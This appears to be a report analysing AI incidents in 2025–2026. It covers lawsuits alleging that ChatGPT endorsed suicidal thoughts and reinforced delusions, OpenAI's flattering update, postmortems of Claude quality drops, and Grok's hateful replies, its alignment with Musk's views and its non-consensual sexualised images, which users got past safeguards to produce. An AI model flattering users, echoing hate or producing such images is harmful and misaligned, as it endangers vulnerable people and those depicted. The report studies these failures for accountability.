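The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations with ChatGPT were but did not end them, because the company put continued use ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025).

That November, OpenAI replied in court that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

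Both sides' facts could be true. A chatbot can recommend help many times and still give dangerous replies in between, and such replies may do the most harm to people already at risk. But ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect, so a death after long conversations does not establish that the chatbot caused it.

The flattering update cannot have contributed to Raine's death, because he died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before its release. If GPT-4o did contribute, the fault was in a version that OpenAI had considered normal, and rolling back to an earlier version might not have corrected it.

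Other families and users have made similar claims. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases so that one judge in San Francisco could handle their common questions. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises the allegations, including claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. *Case Update*, published by Tech Justice Law, which has brought many of the suits, describes the cases as arising from GPT-4o. The proceedings are still at an early stage. In August 2026 the judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

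A separate federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions for weeks. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit because the family had also sued in a state court, but a judge rejected this argument in April 2026 and let the case continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not rule on whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths, and no court appears to have decided that question in any of these cases.

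OpenAI's defence varies by case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a suit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Newer suits also concern medical advice. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* describes an October 2026 complaint by the parents of Bowen Wan, who died after reducing her daily dose of the drug from 400 milligrams to zero.

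State governments have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and the attorneys general of eight more states on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful. They also cite some models' flattery as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged and make them dependent.

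OpenAI's postmortem supports part of this accusation. The company rewarded replies that users liked, then released the April 2025 update because users in the trial liked it. But the postmortem is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate people, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Milder flattery that brings users back without provoking complaints could still serve the company's commercial interest, and neither the quick rollback nor the postmortem rules that out.

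## Claude's drops in quality in 2025 and 2026

ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins came from training. A chatbot can also get worse without any change to its model, because a lot of other software runs between the model and its users. Anthropic, which develops Claude, twice investigated complaints that Claude had become less capable. Each time it found three faults, all outside the model.

When a user sends Claude a message, Anthropic's software chooses a server, adds standing instructions and the earlier conversation, and runs the model. The model calculates a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A mistake at any of these steps can spoil the reply.

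### Three faults in August 2025

Users began reporting worse replies in early August 2025, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the small, medium and large Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the following dates.

| Fault | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | Fix released from September 4, and on all of Anthropic's own platforms by September 16 |
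| Corrupted output | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | August 25 | August 28 for Opus, September 2 for Sonnet |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

From August 5, Anthropic's software sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a coming version of the model that could take in a million tokens at once, and the replies were worse. The misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

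About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of users affected was much higher than the share of messages because each person sends many messages. If 0.8% of messages are misrouted at random, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual errors were clustered, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. Some users therefore had a long run of bad replies while others saw nothing wrong.

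The corrupted output came from a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. The software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English reply could contain a Thai greeting, or code could contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic dealt with this quickly on Opus 4.1, its best model. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a status notice of a 56.5-hour drop in Opus 4.1's quality over the same dates. But Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted output for another five days.

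### The compiler fault, step by step

To pick a token, the software keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, discards the rest, and chooses at random among those it kept. This requires sorting the tokens by probability, which is complicated because Claude is too large for one chip and runs on many.

1. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the TPU software occasionally lost the most probable token when they had set it to pick that token every time. They added a workaround.
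2. They later traced the loss to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. In 16 bits, 0.4000 and 0.4008 both round to about 0.4004, so one step can find a tie where another finds a clear winner. When the steps disagreed about which token was the most probable, that token could disappear.
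3. On August 26, 2025, engineers released new code that corrected the rounding. They believed they had solved the underlying problem, so they removed the workaround.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a different fault. To save more time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but for certain models and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) it sometimes returned completely wrong results.
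5. With the workaround gone, the wrong results reached users.

Dropping the most likely token does a lot of damage to the output. If the model gives the right next token a probability of 97% and the software drops it, the software has to choose from tokens that share the remaining 3%.

The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there as a precaution. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which was no longer much slower than the approximate one.

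Removing a workaround once its cause is gone is good practice, so the change was hardly careless. The episode fits the principle of Sculley and colleagues that changing anything changes everything. Routinely comparing results with an exact calculation, across many batch sizes, might have caught the fault. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

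Complaints returned in March 2026, this time mainly about Claude Code. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes. The changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

| Change | Models | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 4 | April 7 |
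| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | March 26 | April 10 |
| Length limit on replies | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | April 16 | April 20 |

Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, and an effort setting controls how much it writes. More reasoning generally improves the work but takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests suggested that medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable, so the company made it the default and told users in a dialog box. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. The software was working as its engineers intended, but they had misjudged what users wanted. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium, and in April the company reversed what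 it called "the wrong tradeoff".

The second change contained a bug. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, giving it a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also keeps a processed copy of a recent conversation in a cache, so that the next message takes less computation. After an hour without activity, that copy is gone and the whole conversation needs processing again. Engineers therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, the software deleted it again at every turn for the rest of the session. As Claude lost more of the record of why it had done things, it became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also repeatedly invalidated the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

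Anthropic added the length limit to the system prompt because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. The line told the model to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

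### How many requests it takes to notice

Suppose Claude succeeds on 80% of requests, and a fault halves that rate for the 0.8% of requests it affects. Average success falls by 0.8% × 40 = 0.32 percentage points, from 80% to 79.68%. To notice a drop of size d in a success rate p, engineers need about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / d²

graded requests from before the fault and as many from after it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level (two-sided) and 80% power, which is the chance of catching a real drop. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.0032, n is 245,000 in each group.

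The formula assumes that requests are independent and equally hard in both periods. Neither assumption held in August 2025, since bad replies clustered in particular conversations, so more requests would have been needed than the formula gives. When the misrouting reached 16%, the drop in this example would have been 6.4 points, and fewer than 700 requests in each group would have been enough to detect it.

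Anthropic had plenty of requests from its millions of users, but it lacked a way of knowing which replies were good. If engineers had compared the two kinds of server, at 80% success against 40%, about 30 graded replies from each would usually have been enough to show the difference. They had no particular reason to make that comparison until they suspected the routing.

The drop caused by the length limit was moderately hard to detect. If the 3% drop means three percentage points, and the success rate was again 80%, the formula gives about 2,800 attempts needed with each version of the prompt. Running the same tasks with both versions would reduce that number.

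Outsiders have much less data than Anthropic. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public tracker that gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. For the tracker to call a change significant, it must be at least 13.8 points over one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points over 350 tasks or 2.3 points over 1,400. In January 2026, Thariq, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed on Hacker News that Anthropic had introduced a fault on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. In two days, such a tracker runs 100 tasks, enough to detect a drop of about ten points. In the same discussion, a co-author of the programming benchmark SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

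### Why Anthropic took weeks

In both years the faults overlapped, and each affected different users on different dates, so the complaints seemed to describe a vague general decline. When complaints jumped on August 29, 2025, engineers did not at first connect them with that day's routine server change.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company already tested new versions on small groups of users first, but this had not caught the problem either. Privacy rules that most users would want to keep also slowed the investigation. Engineers have only limited access to conversations that users have not reported, so they often could not examine the bad replies.

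In 2026, many Anthropic staff were using a different build of Claude Code from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug harder to reproduce. One ran on internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions even when engineers tested the public version. The bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find its cause.

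Some customers routinely returned to sessions they had left idle for an hour, which Anthropic described as a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A few testers who worked the way he does would have run into the bug every day.

Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also read the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, and the engineers already knew which changes contained it. They did not report how many false alarms either model raised. Automated review matters more as AI writes more of the software. By October 2026, Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model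 of Claude Code* (2026).

### What users found, and whether Anthropic believed them

The most detailed outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she found Claude reasoning less and reading less before editing files.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to the analysis on Hacker News in April 2026, while medium effort was still the default. He thanked the author but disputed part of the method, saying that Claude Code had stopped displaying reasoning, so saved sessions could look as if Claude had not reasoned at all. He called medium effort "a sweet spot" for most users and explained how to raise the effort level. When others replied that high effort had not helped, he asked them to send in their sessions. A commenter who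 claimed to have written the analysis accused Anthropic of cutting reasoning to about a tenth and hiding it.

Both sides were partly right. Hidden reasoning could well distort a count based on saved files. But the analysis also dated much of the decline to February, before any of the three changes described in the postmortem, so those changes cannot explain that part. Cherny attributed it to the hidden display and to a new mode, introduced on February 9, in which the model sets the length of its own reasoning. He did not mention the deletion bug, which was active when he replied and caused the kind of forgetfulness that users were describing.

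Many users felt that Anthropic had treated them as the problem, and some told the company so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejected the claim that it had not been open, and pointed to its postmortem. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) accuses the company of silently degrading the product for seven weeks. The accusation is unfair about the effort setting, which Anthropic announced, but Anthropic made the other two changes without warning users that quality might suffer.

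Some initial doubt was reasonable. Willison had observed in 2025 that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded, and people notice more mistakes as they use a tool for harder work. Some of the outside figures from 2026 are also weak. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality, but Nolan does not explain how the team combined defects, security problems and completion rates into one number. The security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of Opus 4.7's tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1, but a comparison of two models is almost no evidence of a decline over those weeks.

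Users also suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was making its models worse to save it. The company denied in both years that it degrades its models on purpose, though it told Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure. The suspicion has some basis for the effort setting, since less reasoning saves computing power, whatever the main motive was. It makes little sense for the deletion bug, which wasted computing power by causing cache misses.

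InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The user quotes the words "short and concise", which do not appear in the line Anthropic published, so they may well come from a different instruction.

### Promised changes, and the months since April 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, tests that run continuously on the live system, and better tools for investigating complaints without reading private conversations. Seven months later, its tests again failed to reproduce the problems users were reporting. The promises had mostly concerned the servers, while the new faults were in the product built on top of them. This suggests that the company drew too narrow a lesson from the 2025 faults, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its promises.

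In April 2026, Anthropic promised that more staff would use the exact public build and that every change to Claude Code's system prompt would go through a broad set of tests on each model. It also promised a longer trial and a gradual release for changes that might reduce intelligence. These measures match the causes well, but a longer trial would still miss a fault as rare as the early misrouting unless somebody graded a very large number of replies.

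Anthropic does not appear to have published another postmortem of a silent drop in quality between April and early December 2026, although there have been claims of such a drop. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports that Claude Code's success rate on programming tasks fell from about 65% to 52% some weeks after the release of Opus 4.7. Brown sells a service for switching between models, so he has an interest in the result. He also reports the 52% for a single day, and 95 days of testing at the 5% level would produce about five significant days by chance alone.

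Software can detect outright failures immediately by counting failed requests, but a silent drop in quality produces no error codes. On June 16, 2026, about 10% of requests to several Claude models began to return errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows a first public notice six minutes later and a full recovery within about two hours. On November 27, engineers released a fix for errors in Claude Fable 5.2 six minutes after the first notice, according to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

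## Grok's repeated failures and fixes, 2025–2026

Changes to Grok's instructions had much more visible effects than the single line in Claude Code's system prompt that lowered Claude's result on one test by 3%. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, a company founded by Elon Musk. It replies publicly when users tag its account on Musk's social network, X, so many people can see a fault within hours.

Grok failed conspicuously in May 2025, in July 2025 and around January 2026. Each time, xAI or X announced a repair.

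### An unauthorised edit, May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white South Africans, in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes one user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the theory. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many of them were deleted.

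After more than a day of silence, xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that person was an employee, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the employee bypassed xAI's existing review of prompt changes.

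xAI reversed the edit and promised extra checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change (IT-Online). A new team would watch for bad answers around the clock.

These measures addressed the cause, and the failure does not seem to have recurred on that topic. Less than two months later, different instructions caused a worse failure.

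### Retired instructions return, July 2025

*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how, over the July 4 weekend, xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Late on July 7, a separate code update went live. Grok then praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked Jewish surnames to anti-white activism. It also insulted Turkey's president, and a Turkish court restricted access to its content, according to eWeek.

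xAI blamed the code update. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, it said the update had brought back a set of "deprecated" instructions, meaning ones its engineers had retired. They included "tell it like it is" and "reflect the tone and context of the post", according to Dataconomy. The second is harmless for most posts, but when somebody tags Grok under a hateful post, it amounts to an order to answer in kind.

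The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company froze Grok's account from Tuesday to Saturday, removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

It is unclear how much the published line contributed. The timing favours xAI's explanation, because the line was in place at least a day before the code update. But both changes pushed Grok in the same direction, and xAI does not appear to have published a test of either one alone.

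Musk also blamed the model, writing on July 12 that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative). He expected the next foundation model to be much better. If he was right, Grok had learned the tendency in training, and removing the instructions that brought it out left it in place.

Grok 4, released that same week, soon had related faults. According to xAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), when users asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the internet and picked up the viral "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it searched for the views of xAI or Musk to match its answer to theirs. xAI edited the prompt again. The surname fault was a form of feedback, since Grok 4 was drawing on coverage of the earlier failure. Restoring the old instructions could not remove that coverage from the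 internet.

### Why editing instructions is risky

The system prompt comes before every conversation, so an edit can reach every user within minutes. That speed is useful in an emergency, and OpenAI relied on it the night before it began rolling back the update that made its model flatter users. But an edit can also skip the weeks of tests and the staged release that a new model normally goes through, because it looks like a small change of wording. Engineers could try each edit on a small share of conversations first.

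Testing also has to include situations in which an instruction does harm. Anthropic's first tests of its length limit were too narrow, and "Reflect the tone" would pass any test made up of polite questions. Any comparison of old and new prompts for a bot like Grok should therefore include hostile messages.

### Whether the May promises covered the July fault

The review that xAI promised in May would probably not have caught the cause of the July failure. It was meant to stop employees from editing the prompt without approval, but in July a code update added the old text, so a reviewer who checked only edits to the prompt could have missed it. Publishing the prompt would not have helped either, unless the published version included everything the code added.

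xAI could have caught the fault by checking the complete text that reached the model, or by running the updated system on hostile posts before release. Ordinary code review might also have worked, if the reviewer knew that this part of the code supplied instructions. Round-the-clock monitoring was supposed to limit the damage when other checks failed, but the faulty update still ran for 16 hours.

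Publishing Grok's prompt helped in one way, by letting outsiders read the "politically incorrect" line. But the line was in xAI's official prompt and the company never described it as unauthorised, and review can't prevent an edit that the people in charge want.

### Sexualised images, January 2026

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users discovered that Grok would undress real people in photographs if asked. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that researchers had found it producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour, including some of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at at least 23,000. The evidence doesn't support such a firm minimum, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the figure from a sample.

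X initially held users responsible. In early January, its safety team warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026)). X then restricted the tool in stages (TechSpot; DW).

| Date in 2026 | Change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Only paying subscribers can have Grok make or edit images in public replies | Free users can still edit images on X's website, in its app and in Grok's separate app |
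| January 14 | The Grok account stops editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users | The announced block covers the Grok account, not the separate app |
| January 14 | X blocks the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear where this is illegal | Users elsewhere can still generate them |

The behaviour therefore lasted at least two weeks before X introduced a block for all users. The first restriction did little to stop the images, since subscribers could still make them. Its stated purpose was to deter anonymous abuse, because paying users are easier to identify.

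Later reports suggest that the January measures helped but did not solve the problem. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on Grok's platform, though some may date from before the block. In September, the Hungarian site PCWPlus, citing The New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, reported that X had tightened its control of Grok but that users were still posting child abuse material there (*Bármit is mond Elon Musk, az X-re átnevezett Twitteren még mindig vannak*).

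The most direct evidence that the repair did not fully work is that Grok still made sexualised images when users told it that the people shown had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) attributes this finding to Reuters but gives neither the date of the tests nor the number of attempts, so the finding shows that users could get past the safeguards but not how often they did.

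### Faults and choices

The May failure came from a lapse in xAI's control over its staff. The July failure was partly accidental, because nobody meant to bring back the old instructions. But xAI had written those instructions, and it had deliberately told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

The January images resulted mainly from choices about what to allow. Mexico Business News' *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown* describes a philosophy of minimal moderation at xAI, intended to challenge what Musk calls "woke" orthodoxy. This approach led to a "spicy mode" and an image tool with fewer restrictions on adult content. Maintenance such as monitoring and rollbacks won't stop images the company permits, because engineers use it to correct departures from what the company intends.

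The country block also reflects a choice to have Grok generate or refuse pictures of real women in underwear based on local law rather than the women's consent.

X's argument that users are responsible has some merit, because they type the requests and many know that the person shown has not consented, which software often cannot determine. But X decides which requests Grok refuses, and Grok made such images much easier to produce and spread. The January 14 block also shows that X could restrict the tool once it decided to.

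Vergnolle goes further, arguing that Grok's safeguards were "removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess" and market value. She cites a report, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million late that year. If the staffing figure is right, it is strong evidence that xAI gave safety a low priority. Some of her other evidence is weaker because it consists of one side's claims in lawsuits, including allegations that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images and left out standard safeguards.

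### Investigations in Britain, the EU and elsewhere

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. On January 15, it welcomed X's new measures but continued the investigation. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that British online safety law does not cover every chatbot. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the law covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography. Ofcom is therefore investigating X as a social network, and Digital Policy Alert records Ofcom's decision that xAI fell outside its jurisdiction.

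Ofcom also announced that its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March using accounts it controlled. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. It had found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X, but this had no direct connection to the Grok reports, and X then corrected it. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as open, with no provisional decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

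In September 2025, the European Commission asked X about Grok's antisemitic posts. On January 26, 2026, it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X assessed Grok's features before adding them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had not reached a decision by early December 2026.

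Since December 2, the EU's AI Act has also banned systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose and those placed on the market without reasonable safety measures, so weak safeguards alone can now violate the Act. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

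The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lack a proper framework to enforce the ban. This should matter less for Grok on X, because the Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large platforms. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules when it has not yet enforced the old ones against X. Her objection is reasonable, but the ban applies directly to the AI system, while the older law depends on how a platform assesses and manages its risks.

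California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026, and several countries blocked Grok or started their own inquiries (LexisNexis). In July, Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*).

### What developers must report after an incident

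California and the EU now require developers of the largest models to report certain incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The EU duty, in Article 55 of the AI Act, is separate from the duties for high-risk systems such as welfare scoring. It has applied since August 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce it only on August 2, 2026 (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

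| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What developers report | Deaths or injuries from tampering with or theft of the model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage and breaches of rules that protect fundamental rights, with possible corrective measures |
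| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days for a first report |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety authority in urgent cases | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's law would probably not have required a report on any of the three Grok failures, because it focuses on physical injury and catastrophic risk. The EU defines reportable incidents more broadly. The sexualised images could well count as a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, and the antisemitic posts might too, although the reporting duty did not yet apply in July 2025. The May replies would be hard to fit under either law.

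Neither law requires a developer to publish a postmortem. The public still depends largely on what companies choose to disclose, and xAI's explanations of the May and July failures were voluntary.

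## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The seven cases contain twelve failures, because several systems failed more than once. The time to notice runs from the start of the fault to the first known sign that somebody had noticed it.

| Failure | Cause | Who noticed first | Time to notice | First response | Lasting repair | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers, 2021 | Forecasts lagged the market; offers too high | Not known | Not known | Pause in buying | None; Zillow withdrew | No; service closed |
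| Epic sepsis alert, from 2018 | Poor definition of sepsis in training | Outside researchers | About 3 years | Epic disputed the findings | Redesigned model | Not known; many hospitals kept the old model |
| Rotterdam welfare scores, 2017–21 | Unrepresentative training data | Not known | Not known, at most 4 years | Changes to the inputs | None; city suspended the model | Bias survived four changes of inputs |
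| Amsterdam welfare scores, 2023 | Bias correction failed on new applicants | The city | Months | End of the pilot | None; city abandoned the model | It was itself a reversed return of an earlier bias |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Software update | Waymo | About a week | Hotfix | Not known | Yes |
| ChatGPT's flattery, 2025 | Update with a new reward signal | OpenAI's testers, vaguely | Before release | Edited instructions | Rollback | Not known |
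| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | Reward for a playful style | An OpenAI researcher | Weeks | Personality retired | Not known; reward removed, data filtered | Yes, in GPT-5.5 |
| Claude, 2025 | Faults in server software | Users | Days | Fixes and rollbacks | Corrected software | Different silent faults in 2026 |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Changes to settings, code and instructions | Users | Weeks | Setting made easier to see | Changes reversed, bug fixed | Not known |
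| Grok, May 2025 | Unauthorised edit to instructions | Users | Hours | Edit reversed | Review of edits | Other instructions failed in July |
| Grok, July 2025 | Update restored old instructions | Probably users | At most 16 hours | Account frozen | Old code removed | Related faults within days |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2026 | Permissive design | Users | Not known | Limited to paying users | Partial block | Yes |

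### Outsiders, updates and passed tests

People outside the company that built the system noticed the problem first in six of the twelve failures. The company noticed first in four, and the order is unclear in the other two. Todd Underwood, who ran reliability teams for machine learning at Google, told other engineers in *ML Outage Fable* (2021) that "many incidents are detected first in public" because model quality is hard to monitor.

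Builders did not always benefit from being the first to notice a problem. OpenAI released an update that made its model flatter users despite testers' doubts, and Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on a hotfix.

An update or other deliberate change caused seven of the failures. Six of those seven involved chatbots, whose developers change them constantly, so the count partly reflects the choice of cases. The Epic alert, Rotterdam's model and Grok's image tool had their faults from the start. Zillow's failure was largely due to drift, and the cause of Amsterdam's reversed bias is uncertain.

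In at least six failures, the system did well in tests before the fault reached the public. Epic tested against a poor definition of sepsis, Amsterdam tested on past applicants, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. Anthropic's tests missed the faults in both years, and Waymo has not explained why its tests missed the school bus fault. More tests of the same kind probably would not have helped in most of these cases.

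Operators often restricted a system instead of repairing it. GPT-5.5 was instructed not to mention goblins, and X first limited who could make images. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine-learning engineers, describes the same practice in ordinary business systems. Dealing with a fault in the model took a long time, so eight of the engineers looked for quicker ways to restore performance, mostly by adding hand-written rules and filters. These piled up over the years until the system became what some engineers called a "jungle".

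Zillow, Rotterdam and Amsterdam gave up their systems. Of the nine failures in systems that stayed in use, four returned in the same or a closely related form. After two more, Claude's in 2025 and Grok's in May 2025, new faults with similar effects appeared within eight months.

### Harm, ownership and feedback

Fixing a system does not always undo the harm it caused. Someone who gets a bad edit from Claude Code can usually undo it and try again. A city can repay a benefit it wrongly cut, but it cannot take back a home visit, and nobody can reverse a death from untreated sepsis. An operator can reasonably release a system and fix faults as they appear if the harm is reversible, but restricting the system early matters much more when it isn't. This is why Austin's school district wanted Waymo's cars off the road while children were boarding buses.

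The amount of harm also depends on scale. If a system produces n outputs a day and a fault spoils a share q of them, the number of bad outputs is

n · q · (days to notice + days to repair).

If a chatbot sends a million replies a day and 1% of them are bad for three days, it produces 30,000 bad replies. A welfare model that makes ten decisions a day and gets 10% of them wrong for four years produces about 1,460 bad decisions. That is about a twentieth as many errors, but one wrongful investigation may do more harm than hundreds of bad replies.

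Waymo owned all its cars and could update them within two weeks, and OpenAI rolled back ChatGPT for everyone in about a day. But Epic's customers decide when to upgrade, and more than 100 organisations still used the first sepsis model three years after the second came out. Central control also means that a faulty update reaches everyone quickly. Local control let one Michigan hospital switch the alert off without waiting for Epic.

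Feedback was fastest for Grok, whose replies are public. Zillow had to wait until it resold its houses, and Rotterdam never found out whether most of the people it did not investigate had broken the rules. Slow feedback makes failures slower to fix as well as to find, since engineers need new results to tell whether a fix has worked. Rare failures, such as Waymo's illegal passes of school buses, cause similar delays.

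### How often models lose accuracy with age

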